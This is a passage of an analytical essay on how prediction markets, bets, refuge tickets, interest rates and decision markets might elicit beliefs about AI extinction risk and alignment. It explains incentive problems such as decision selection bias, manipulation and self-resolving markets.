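The price of "yes" stays above zero because hardly anyone gains by pushing it down. At a price of 14%, someone certain that humanity will survive can stake 86 mana on "no" to collect 100 in 2100, a return of 0.2% a year. If she could earn the 4% used earlier elsewhere, she would bet on "no" only when "yes" was priced above 94%. Since "yes" buyers can't collect if they are right, the payout gives nobody a reason to correct any price between 0 and 94%.

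Scrooge McDuck, a LessWrong user, gives both of these reasons in a post about similar markets with a 2040 deadline, and concludes that "they trade more like opinion polls". That seems right, except that opinions here are weighted by the mana behind them. Some "yes" buyers may also hope to sell at a profit when public alarm rises. The 14% is therefore weak evidence that some traders take the risk seriously, or expect others to. It isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction, or an upper or lower limit on it. A sudden jump might be more informative, since it would at least show that something had changed traders' minds.

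Manifold's market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* is conditional on extinction, so no trader can ever win. On 9 May 2026, after nine people had traded, Anthropic was at 55%, OpenAI at 48% and Google DeepMind at 35%. In *AI Doom Markets*, the creator of several such markets admits that one of them is empty and that its probabilities are "meaningless".

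Other markets, such as Yudkowsky's on why AGI might go well, pay out only if people survive. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is about whether Yudkowsky will then admit he was wrong. It resolves N/A if every human dies within 24 months of that automation, but nobody would be alive to refund the traders.

A more ingenious version is Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct*. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100 on what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction, or something worse, by 2075. A pessimist can win this bet, since the experts may decide that humanity was lucky to survive. But they will know that it did survive, which will probably lower their answers. One user also asked what happens if the creator is dead by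 2100. The price was 38% on 13 September 2025, with only 17 traders.

### Asking forecasters for their true beliefs

When this problem came up in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, someone replied on behalf of Metaculus that the site encourages forecasters "to predict their true beliefs" on questions where extinction biases the incentives.

Metaculus's scoring rule doesn't reward honesty on questions about human extinction. A forecaster receives points only if humanity survives, in which case the answer is "no". If she cared only about points, she would enter the lowest probability the site accepts, even if she thought extinction nearly certain. Metaculus reasonably relies on forecasters not caring much about points they would receive in 2100, but this makes the result a survey of their opinions.

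Metaculus forecasts are much lower than Manifold's price. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), which allows for a few survivors, was at 2% among 76 forecasters as of 29 October 2025. An older question on human extinction from any cause by 2100 (jzima, 2017) was at 1% on 8 November 2025. The two sites attract different people and reward them differently, so the gap doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

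### Paying the pessimist in advance

A bet on extinction can work if no money has to change hands after the disaster. The optimist pays now, and the pessimist repays with a premium if the world survives. Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Yudkowsky, paying him $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around" on the Earth's surface. If either man dies before then, his heirs take over his side.

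Suppose both could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation. Caplan's $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. If Yudkowsky assigns probability p to extinction by then, he expects to repay $200·(1 − p), which is less than $129 only if p is above 35%. If both men were betting for profit, Yudkowsky's probability was above 35% and Caplan's was below it. Offering them bets at several premiums would narrow the range for each.

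But the bet is also a loan, as the economist Scott Sumner objected in the comments. Doubling $100 over thirteen years amounts to 5.5% annual interest after inflation. Someone who would otherwise borrow at 10% should accept Caplan's terms even if they don't believe in doom. Caplan calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. And Yudkowsky wasn't trying to make a profit. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he half-jokingly hoped to use Caplan's record to keep the world intact. He added that the bet did not necessarily express a firm view.

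*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second taker, Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and owes $500 on the same date, again adjusted for inflation. He pays interest of at least 19% a year, which is harder to explain as ordinary borrowing. With the same 2% alternative, Colbourn can expect to come out ahead only if he puts the chance of doom above roughly 46%.

Default is the biggest obstacle to making these bets at scale. If the lender sees a 20% chance that the pessimist won't repay in a surviving world, the highest probability of doom at which the lender would offer Caplan's 2017 terms falls from 35% to 19%. It is also hard to collect from a pessimist who has spent everything because he expected the end. The lender could demand security, but putting money in escrow would stop the pessimist from spending it before the disaster, which would defeat the purpose of paying him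 early. A house would work better as security because the pessimist can live in it until the end.

### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson suggested letting people trade something that keeps its value until very near extinction. Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets* describes the market in disaster shelter tickets that he proposed at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. The shelter might be a mine with years of food and power. Each ticket would give its holder a place there for a set period, and people would trade them years ahead. Some tickets would be valid only after a stated event, such as a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia.

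The price of a refuge ticket would also rise and fall with interest rates and general wealth. Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort*, on Overcoming Bias, therefore pairs each refuge with an equally basic hotel that offers little protection. The number of hotel tickets that buys one refuge ticket would indicate the danger. If that number were lower for tickets valid only when a government adopts some policy than for tickets valid only when it doesn't, this would suggest that traders think the policy reduces the risk.

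The ratio still mixes the chance of disaster with the value of surviving it. If a night in the refuge or the hotel is worth $50, survival is worth $1 million, and the chance of disaster that night is 1 in 100,000, the refuge ticket is worth $60, or 1.2 hotel tickets. It would be worth the same if survival were worth $2 million and the risk were half as large. Comparing policies avoids some of this problem, as long as the policy doesn't change how much people value survival.

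A reader objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson later answered that traders need only a substantial chance of admission, and that broken promises bias the comparison only if they are more likely under one policy than another. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises a problem his answer doesn't address, which is that people who overestimate the danger lose money year after year, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. The post suggests markets on near misses instead, because these are survivable and happen repeatedly.

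The problem is more basic for AI, because a mine full of food may protect people from a pandemic but probably not from a hostile AI far more capable than they are. *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that tickets are relevant only where shelters help. If traders expected AI to kill people in the refuge as surely as people in the hotel, the ratio would not change even if that risk rose sharply.

### Reading beliefs from interest rates

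Bonds already trade in enormous volumes, and their prices depend on what investors expect money to be worth later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect to be dead or very rich have little reason to save. With fewer people willing to lend, interest rates rise. The standard formula for the real interest rate r, the rate after inflation, is

> r = ρ + σg

where ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, g is the growth rate, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% takes the rate from 3% to 31%. Extinction risk works through ρ. Someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be gone next year, and otherwise expects the same income, should borrow at any rate below 100%.

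In a version of the model that allows for uncertainty, a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the 30-year real rate from 2.8% to 5.9%. A 20% chance raises it by 1.1 percentage points. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either did not expect such technology soon or were badly wrong.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) supports the growth half of the argument with data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys in 89 countries. The evidence on extinction is indirect. For instance, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy, but nobody has measured how bond markets respond to changes in the risk of human extinction.

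Real Investment Advice (2026) reports that the 30-year real rate had risen to 3.05% by mid-July 2026, the highest since the US Treasury reintroduced the bond in 2010. The increase since 2022 is larger than the 1.1 points the model associates with a 20% chance by 2043, but AI is only one possible cause. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) links recent jumps to tariffs and the US–Iran war. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, speaking when the rate was 2.75%, attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy. He still thought the rate ruled out any strong expectation of 30% growth soon, but said an expectation of 5% would be hard to detect.

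Researchers disagree even about whether the prospect of AGI raises or lowers interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. Yields fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Maresca offers another explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, when investors differ from one another, AGI can push the risk-free rate close to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. A low rate might then be compatible with a confident forecast of AGI.

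Investors who think the bond market is wrong about extinction risk can't necessarily correct it. Someone who bets on rising interest rates profits only if other investors change their minds before extinction, and they won't have time to do so if a misaligned AI kills everyone overnight.

For questions about alignment, the theory has a limit that better data can't remove. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on asset prices in its model, because investors have no use for an extra dollar after either one. Chow and colleagues' model distinguishes the two only slightly, since its good outcome is 30% growth rather than unlimited wealth. Raising the chance that transformative AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% moves the model's predicted 30-year rate from 5.8% to 6.3%. The actual rate moved four times as far in 2022, which Chow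 and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, war and central banks.

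## When the price helps decide whether the market pays

A laboratory can't use interest rates to decide whether to pause training, and a charity can't use them to decide which safety project to fund, though the rates may reflect some of what investors expect from AI. Hanson proposed decision markets for choices like these. A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, and somebody uses their prices to choose an option. The market on the chosen option pays according to what happens, and the others resolve N/A. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

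Rare resolution alone doesn't make lying profitable, but a decision market can, because a trader's report also helps determine which market pays. Even when everyone bets honestly, the prices can be a poor guide to decisions, because they may reflect the reasons for a choice as well as its consequences.

### Why a pause can look dangerous

Suppose traders bet on whether an AI system will cause a disaster within five years, and they would survive the disaster to collect. They can bet in two markets, one that pays only if a laboratory pauses training and one that pays only if it continues. Before deciding, the laboratory will run safety tests and keep the results private. Everyone agrees on the following chances.

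| Test results | Chance of these results | Chance the laboratory then pauses | Chance of disaster if it pauses | Chance of disaster if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 10% | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| Reassuring | 90% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

Pausing halves the chance of disaster whatever the tests find. But the price of "disaster" would be about 14% in the pause market and 2% in the no-pause market, because two thirds of pauses would follow alarming results. A pause is therefore a sign that the model is dangerous, and a trader who ignored this would lose money. Someone who read the prices as advice would wrongly conclude that pausing makes a disaster more than five times as likely.

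The traders are right that the probability of disaster given that the laboratory pauses, written P(disaster | pause), is 14%. But to choose before seeing any results, the laboratory needs the probability of disaster if it paused regardless of what the tests found, written P(disaster | do(pause)). With the numbers above, this is 2.9%, compared with 5.8% if the laboratory continued regardless of the results.

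Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, list this among the potential problems as "decision selection bias". In 2015, the LessWrong user Anders_H made the general argument in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with an example in which a society that follows such prices makes the wrong decision.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives the example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders have only a rough idea of what the shares would be worth with and without him, while whoever decides knows both values exactly. On the traders' information, the company should dismiss him, but the conditional prices favour keeping him. Hanson designed this as a worst case, and after trying other relationships between the two values, he concludes that the problem is rare overall. It would probably affect a market on pausing AI training, though, because laboratories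 would pause mostly when they had bad news about their models.

Conditional prices can also hide a difference between two options. If traders expect a laboratory that rejects a pause today to adopt one next month, the "continue" market is partly a bet on a slightly later pause, so the two prices will be close together. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson suggests first running a market on a commitment not to adopt the proposal for a long time if it is rejected now.

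### How a lie can pay

Suppose a charity can fund only one of two safety projects, A and B. It runs a market on whether each would meet its goal, and it funds the one with the higher price. Both markets use the logarithmic rule with b = 100. The last person to trade knows that A would succeed with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.55. She finds prices of 0.69 for A and 0.30 for B.

If she is honest, the charity funds A, and she can expect to earn 0.02 for improving A's price by one point. Her much larger correction to B earns nothing, because B's market resolves N/A.

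She does better by pushing A's price down to 0.54 and raising B's to 0.55, its true probability. The charity then funds B, and she expects to earn 13.5. She would expect to lose 5.3 on her false report about A if A's market paid out, but it resolves N/A and she gets her stake back. The charity ends up funding a project with a 55% chance of success instead of one with a 70% chance.

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes such a lie as costless after the fact.

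A trader who knows that the favourite is bad has a different reason to mislead the charity. Suppose A's price is 0.69 but its true chance of success is only 0.20, while B's price is a correct 0.50. If she lowers A's price to 0.20, the charity switches to B, A's market resolves N/A and she earns nothing. If she lowers it only to 0.51, the charity still funds A, and she can expect to earn about 31 because A will probably fail. The market therefore rewards her only for corrections that don't change the decision.

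Hanson doubts that these incentives matter much when many traders compete. His doubt is reasonable in the first example, because if there were still time to trade, someone else who knew the truth could expect to earn 5.3 by moving A back to 0.70, and the charity would fund the better project.

Competition helps less in the second example. A newcomer who also knows that A is bad can profit by lowering A's price a little further, but not by pushing it below B's. People who already own "yes" shares in A would gain from that, because they would get their money back, but they would have to realise before the market closed that they had made a bad bet. Nobody can count on that when a technical alignment question has only a handful of informed traders.

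### Why no payment formula is enough

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can guarantee that traders in a decision market do best by reporting honestly. The result holds even for traders who consider only the payment for their current report and ignore later chances to trade.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, extended this to every decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. The core of the proof is as follows. Suppose the charity is certain to reject B, and two traders disagree only about B. Any given report has the same expected payment for both traders, because the payment depends only on what happens to A, and they agree about A. So no payment formula can make each trader strictly prefer to report her own belief about B.

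The word "strictly" matters. If a charity paid every trader a fixed fee, traders would have no reason to lie, but they would also have no reason to be honest or do any research.

The result is about several people trading in turn. As Chen and colleagues explain, Othman and Sandholm also showed that a decision-maker can get a single expert to reveal the best option. A charity could promise an adviser a bonus if the project it funds on her advice succeeds. The bonus gives her a reason to name the better project, but not to report an honest probability for the other one.

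*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that a decision-maker can sometimes reward honesty without choosing at random if all forecasters report at once and can't see one another's reports. Each forecaster is then unsure which option will win, so a report on any option might count. The result requires forecasters to share the same starting beliefs and meet some further technical conditions. Secret reporting also gives up a public price that people can see and correct, which is much of the reason for running a market.

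### Choosing at random, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues' repair keeps the market but changes both the choice and the payments. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of selection and announces how those chances will depend on the final prices. After drawing an option, it divides the ordinary payment on that option by the chance it had. If s is the ordinary score and d is the chance of selection, the new score is

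> s/d

The trader receives s/d with probability d, so her expected payment is s. Her expected total is therefore the same as if she had traded in separate markets that were all sure to pay, and she can no longer gain by influencing the choice. The prices also become causal, because a random draw with known odds makes the choice and the scaling removes any connection between those odds and other news.

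Suppose the charity in the two-project example funds the project with the higher price 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The table compares the last trader's expected earnings from being honest and from pushing A down to 0.54. In both cases she raises B to its true 0.55.

| How the charity chooses and pays | Honest report | False report on A |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher price, ordinary payments | 0.02 | 13.5 |
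| 90% and 10%, ordinary payments | 1.4 | 11.6 |
| 90% and 10%, scaled payments | 13.5 | 8.1 |

Random choice alone leaves the lie far more profitable. With scaling as well, honesty pays best.

If the charity deliberately leaves a 10% chance of funding B, the worse project, instead of A, it gives up 1.5 percentage points of expected success. It also has to be ready for a much larger loss, because scaling multiplies its usual maximum loss of 69 by ten if it draws an option that had a 10% chance, and by a hundred if the chance was 1%.

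*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same trade-off. A sponsor can make the chance of a bad choice as small as it likes, but traders' rewards then vary wildly and the sponsor's worst-case loss grows.

A sponsor with a fixed budget can work out how much randomness it needs. Suppose both markets opened at 0.50, and A closed at 0.70 and B at 0.55. Before scaling, the charity could owe traders at most 9.5 on B. With a budget of 100, it has to give B at least a 9.5% chance of being chosen, and with a budget of 1,000, about 1% is enough. Chen and colleagues' rule gives each option its minimum chance and then assigns the remaining probability to the best one.

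Traders face larger swings too. Under the ordinary rule, a trader who raises B from 0.30 to 0.55 can lose 44 if B fails. If B has only a 10% chance of being selected, she can lose 442, and she has to put that up as collateral even though the charity will probably fund A. Chen and colleagues admit that their scheme needs either variable payouts or large upfront costs, and that both are undesirable.

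*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) confirms that a forecaster expects the same payoff as from separate markets on each option. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) adds an insurance scheme that moves the market creator's risk to a third party. Insurance would help a charity that can't cover a rare bill of several thousand, but the charity could still have to fund the worse project.

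The hardest problem to solve is credibility. Once trading ends, the decision-maker has the forecasts and a strong reason to ignore the random draw if it picks the option traders rated worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who runs markets to decide which of two software developers to hire. They concede that deliberately risking the slower one is "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect the manager to ignore the draw, they again have an incentive to lie. A laboratory would find it even harder to keep a promise to release, one time in twenty, whichever of two models traders considered more dangerous.

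### A fundamental flaw or a minor one

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how, in June 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued that the gap between conditional and causal probabilities is a "fundamental flaw" in futarchy. Part of Hanson's answer to this problem had been to let prices determine the decision, so that no hidden information could influence it. Dynomight claimed that this doesn't work either, and used an example with two coins to show why.

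Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has the same face on both sides, and there is a 59% chance that the face is heads. Each coin has a market that pays $1 if it lands heads. When trading ends, the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other.

Suppose the organisers will reveal, a day before trading ends, whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. Before then, a share in B is worth buying at almost any price below $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and the share will pay, but if it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organisers won't flip it and the buyer will get a refund. Traders therefore bid B's price far above A's, even though A is more likely to land heads.

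In this first version, early prices mislead anyone who reads them, but they don't cause a bad decision, because everyone knows which kind of coin B is by the time trading ends. When Manifold users traded on a version of the puzzle, Dynomight acknowledged that the closing prices did reflect causality.

Dynomight then proposed a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day, there is a one-in-thirty chance that the organisers end trading and flip a coin, and an equal chance that they reveal the truth about B. If trading ends first, a share in B is worth 59 cents. If the truth comes out first, the share either pays $1 or is refunded. A buyer breaks even at about 74 cents, so B's price stays above A's until the truth comes out. If trading ends before then, the organisers flip the worse coin.

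They lose only one percentage point by doing so. But under the same rules, the price would exceed 60 cents for any trick coin with more than about a 43% chance of being the kind that always lands heads, so the organisers could choose an option up to 17 points worse than the one they rejected.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both versions produce "greatly biased" prices and that it would be a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of them. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price but before somebody decides. To avoid this, he recommends announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the right time will come, he would hold a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

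A firm closing time helps because a trader whose own purchase puts an option in the lead can't treat that lead as evidence that someone else knows better. If B is worth 59 cents and she buys it at 61 just before the close, when no new information can come out, she has overpaid by 2 cents.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the theory than their titles suggest. Both accept that conditional prices can differ from causal ones, that early prices can be badly wrong, and that choosing at random would fix the problem. They mainly disagree about how often a real organisation can ensure that no relevant news arrives between the price and the decision.

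This arrangement would be hard for a laboratory considering a pause to adopt. If its staff could use the test results to bet before the decision, an alarming result would move the prices to 20% for pausing and 40% for continuing, which is the right comparison. But the laboratory would have to let employees trade on unpublished evidence that its own model is dangerous. It would also have to set a decision date, but it may want to pause the day something goes wrong. Hanson's "wait" option addresses this in principle, but it needs enough informed traders for a new set of markets at every possible decision time.

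### Randomising only one way

Hanson also proposes a less harmful form of randomisation. An organisation would randomly reject perhaps 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, because failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the market would have to pay only on the random decisions for this to work.

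The pause example suggests that the reader is right. If the laboratory randomly continued training after 5% of its decisions to pause, and the "continue" market paid whenever training continued, its price would rise only from 2.4% to 2.6%. If that market paid only when training continued at random after a decision to pause, its price would be 27%, against 14% in the pause market. Both prices would then cover cases in which the laboratory had decided to pause, so comparing them would correctly show that pausing halves the risk.

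But in those random cases the laboratory would continue training when it had seen enough to want to stop, which would double the chance of disaster. For safety measures, it is usually less harmful to randomize in the opposite direction from the one Hanson recommends. The laboratory could randomly order a pause in 5% of the cases where it would have continued, and let the pause market pay only then. The prices would be 1.2% for pausing and 2.4% for continuing, again in the correct ratio, and the experiment would take money and time without reducing safety.

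The long wait would still make these prices unreliable. The pause market would pay out about 4% of the time. Suppose bettors otherwise get a refund after a month, but wait five years for the answer if their bets stand, and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Someone who correctly puts the probability at 1.2% would have no reason to bet against a price below about 23%. In the "continue" market, someone who correctly puts it at 2.4% would have no reason to bet against a price below about 20%, so the two prices could even end up in the wrong order.

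### Whether traders can create the bias themselves

Hanson's remedies address information that reaches the decision from outside the market. A later critic argues that traders can create the same bias on their own, by using the choice of policy as a convenient way to bet on how things are going in general. The critic concludes that futarchy is parasitic on the organisation it governs, because traders keep the profits while the organisation is left with bad policies.

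Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and the chance of disaster is 2% if it is easy and 20% if it is hard. A laboratory uses a decision market to help decide whether to cut its safety budget. The cut would raise the risk by three percentage points in either case. Traders all believe the laboratory will make the cut 80% of the time if AI is easy to control and 20% of the time if it is hard, because people spend less on safety when they feel safe.

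Approval is then good news, so the price of disaster is 8.6% if the laboratory makes the cut and 16.4% if it doesn't. The cut raises the average risk from 11% to 14%, but these prices make it look safer. Likewise, useful precautions look worse than they are, because adopting one suggests that traders are worried. A trader who ignored what approval signals and bet only on the effect of the cut would lose money, so nobody has a reason to correct the prices.

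The weak point of the critic's model is its assumption that the cut wins 80% of the time in one case and 20% in the other. The model doesn't derive these odds from trading. If the price comparison favoured the cut in both cases, the laboratory would approve it both times, and nobody could learn from the approval whether AI was easy to control. The bias can survive only if the decision depends on something that traders don't yet know when they set the final prices. If they can still trade after seeing the prices that will determine the decision, they already know whatever they could learn from the approval.

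The argument therefore returns to Hanson's condition about timing. The critic has shown how the bias could arise without an outside cause, but not that it normally would. The critic also accepts that the bias fades when traders already agree about the general outlook. That helps little with alignment, where informed people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is.

The critic has a stronger objection to markets that pay only on rare random decisions while the decision-maker otherwise follows their prices. Suppose a company wants a laboratory to adopt its safety tool, and each of two markets has a 0.5% chance of paying. With b = 100, pushing the tool's price from a correct 0.60 to 0.90 would cost the company about 0.16 on average, compared with about 31 in a market sure to pay, and the company would probably win the contract.

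Chen and colleagues' scaling removes the part of this objection about trading losses. If the organisers multiply payments by 200, the expected cost of the false price goes back to 31. But the company's possible loss rises from 139 to about 27,700, and an honest trader who wants to correct the price needs similarly large collateral. To reduce the cash both need, the organisers could sell claims that pay $1 only if the draw makes that market pay, and traders could pledge these as collateral. Each claim would cost half a cent, so 27,700 of them would cost 139. The organisers run the draw, so they know the fair price exactly, but they would have to cover the rare large payouts themselves.

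Scaling doesn't remove the company's interest in the contract. Chen and colleagues assume that traders care only about their trading profits, which is false whenever a trader has a stake in the decision. A company that stands to gain $1 million from a contract would gladly lose $31, or even $31,000, on the market. Hanson expects traders like this to attract others who profit by trading against them. Those others would need to know that the price was wrong, have enough money to move it back and be willing to wait for the answer. On a question about alignment, the company selling the tool may be the only trader who meets all three conditions.

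## Paying forecasters when the answer never arrives

Suppose a charity gave $2 million to a team of AI safety researchers five years ago. It now asks forecasters, "Was this alignment agenda worth funding?" The question will never be settled, because the charity can't observe what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, and the research may matter only for AI systems that nobody has built yet. A market that pays only once the true answer is known would have to refund its traders or stay open forever.

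The charity can still pay forecasters by comparing their reports with one another. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of doing this. In all of them, a forecaster's pay depends on what other people report, so honesty is her best strategy only if she expects the others to be honest too. Lehmann therefore advises using bets or proper scoring rules whenever somebody can check the truth.

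### Paying by the closing price

The simplest self-resolving market closes on a set date and pays holders the closing price for each "yes" share, much as Kalshi settled its contract on Khamenei.

If everyone expects the price to close at 0.80, traders buy below 0.80 and sell above it, so it closes there. The same is true of 0.20 or any other price that traders agree on, so every such price is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by departing from it alone. Lehmann calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. He also reports a defence of it by Ahlstrom-Vij, who argues that people generally prefer to tell the truth, so traders' true beliefs are a natural point for them to agree on. But if a famous researcher has praised the agenda, traders could just as naturally agree on his opinion.

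Manipulation is also much cheaper when the market pays by its closing price. With b = 100, a manipulator who pushes a correct price of 0.60 up to 0.90 loses about 31 on average if the market pays on the truth. If it pays by the closing price and 0.90 survives to the close, he earns 23. An honest trader who moves the price back to 0.60 earns 31 if it stays there, but she loses 23 if he pushes it up again before the close. To expect a profit, she must be more than 42% sure that her correction will last, and she can't judge that from her knowledge of the agenda.

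Osipov and Osipov (2022), in *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence*, propose a play-money prediction market that settles by a random draw, with the chance of "yes" equal to the final price. They argue that trading as if the market paid out on the true answer is an equilibrium, provided that no single trader can distort the final price. Traders can also publish their evidence. Someone who has just bought shares has a reason to do so, because persuading others raises the price, but she has the same reason to publish a bad argument that is persuasive. It is reasonable to assume that no single trader can distort the price in a large crowd, but if only twenty people understand a research agenda, one determined trader could probably set it.

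### A market that stops at random

Srinivasan and colleagues have a more careful design. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and gives one probability.
2. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability α.
3. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else's payment depends on the final report.

Suppose a forecaster changes the probability from m to x, and the final report turns out to be f. She receives

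> b·[f·ln(x/m) + (1−f)·ln((1−x)/(1−m))]

This is the logarithmic rule's payment, averaged over an imaginary answer that is "yes" with probability f. The cross-entropy between the final report f and her report x is −[f·ln(x) + (1−f)·ln(1−x)], which measures how badly x predicts such an answer. The formula pays her for lowering the cross-entropy from its value for the previous report. With b = 100, a forecaster would receive the following amounts if the previous report was 0.40.

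| Final report | If she reports 0.60 | If she reports 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −16.2 | −56.1 |
| 0.60 | +8.1 | −2.4 |
| 0.90 | +32.4 | +51.4 |

Her best report is the average she expects for the final report. If she believes 0.60, reports it and convinces the later forecasters that she is honest, that average is also 0.60. They start from everything she knows, and their own evidence may move the probability up or down. If she could predict which, she would already have changed her forecast. She therefore expects to earn 8.1, the same as in a market certain to pay on the truth.

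A forecaster might earn more by misleading the people who follow her. In the paper's example, the market opens at 0.50, and the first forecaster's evidence can lead her to an estimate of either 0.49 or 0.99. In this case it leads her to 0.49. The second and last forecaster knows almost nothing and will roughly repeat her report. With b = 100, she earns about 0.02 by honestly reporting 0.49. If she claims 0.99 instead, he also reports about 0.99, and she earns about 64.

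The remedy is to have enough informed people forecast after her and before the final report. Suppose ten more forecasters follow her, each with independent evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If she falsely reports 0.99, their evidence will often bring the probability back down. She can expect the final report to average about 0.82, and reporting 0.99 loses her about 16.

### How many forecasters it takes

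Srinivasan and colleagues limit how far the final report she expects can differ from her own true belief, whatever she reports:

> difference ≤ ¼·[(1−η)/η − η/(1−η)]·(1−δ)^k

Here k is the number of later forecasters with independent evidence, and η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence under either answer. The number δ measures how much the least informed forecaster's evidence tends to differ between a good agenda and a bad one. If everyone's evidence favors the correct answer 70% of the time, 45 later forecasters are enough to guarantee a difference below one percentage point. At 60%, the guarantee requires 149.

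Honest reporting can become her best strategy before that. If evidence can only be good or bad, her one believable lie is to claim the opposite of what she saw, and the paper's formula gives six later forecasters at either level of accuracy. But evidence about a research agenda varies by degree. If she can pass off one piece of evidence as another that is about 10% stronger, and η is 0.05 and δ is 0.08, the formula gives 152. Both formulas give numbers that are certain to be enough, so fewer forecasters might be enough too. Still, there may not be 152 people with independent knowledge of one alignment agenda.

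Because the market stops at random, forecasters can't know that they are near the end, where they would have nothing to gain from being careful. To score about T people on average, the organisers set α, the chance of stopping after each report, to 1/(T + k). With T = 50 and k = 10, that chance is one in sixty, and the market lasts for sixty reports on average. Each forecaster has an 85% chance that at least ten more reports will follow and hers will be scored. This was also true of the last forecaster, whose report is used to set everyone else's pay, when she made her report.

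### What the proof assumes

The proof has several assumptions, and most of them fit alignment questions poorly. Forecasters must be rational and indifferent to risk, and they must start from a common prior, meaning that any two of them would give the same probability if they had seen the same evidence. But alignment researchers who have read the same papers often disagree sharply. Later forecasters must also be able to work out an earlier forecaster's evidence from her probability alone.

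Another assumption is that forecasters' evidence is independent given the true answer. If the agenda was worth funding, one reviewer's favourable impression must not make another's more likely. The assumption fails if both reviewers based their impressions on the same talk.

Finally, each forecaster must expect the others to be honest. The result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy and everybody updates sensibly on what they see. If the organisers know how small the differences in forecasters' evidence can be, they can choose k so that honesty is strictly best. Otherwise, they can get an approximately truthful equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying while the others are honest.

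Whether ε is small depends on how much a forecaster earns by being honest. With b = 100, moving the probability from 0.55 to an honest 0.60 is worth about 0.5. If ε is 1, a forecaster could still earn about 1.5 by lying, three times as much as from that correction. The guarantee also covers only earnings from the market, so it doesn't limit what a researcher could gain by making her own agenda look good.

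The design also has equilibria in which everyone reports the same number regardless of the evidence. If they all say 0.80 in a market that opened at 0.50, the first forecaster earns 19 and the others earn nothing, because they haven't changed the previous report. Honest forecasters earn more than that on average, so Srinivasan and colleagues expect people to prefer honesty. But they assume forecasters already have evidence. If the expected payment is too small to justify the effort of studying the agenda, repeating the last number is the sensible choice. The paper leaves the question of effort to future work.

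Forecasters could also all swap "yes" and "no", which would pay the same as honesty but would be very hard to coordinate. A more serious problem arises if the organisers pay people sooner by scoring each report against the one a fixed number of places later. If that number is even, forecasters can alternate between reporting 0 and 1. Each report is then the opposite of the one before it and the same as the one it is scored against, and the formula gives an infinite payment. Scoring everyone against one final report prevents this, but then forecasters aren't paid until the market stops.

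### Manipulators and shared mistakes

One critic of the design is mainly worried about manipulation. If M of the N forecasters want to push the probability in a particular direction, the chance that one of them makes the final report is M/N, or about 8% for five among sixty. The critic considers this a real improvement on paying by the closing price, which a manipulator may be able to set wherever he likes. The critic also finds it easier to assume that people will be honest if there is some chance, however small, that the truth will eventually settle the market.

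Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final reports or putting k trusted forecasters at the end. If those forecasters are honest, everyone before them has a reason to be honest too.

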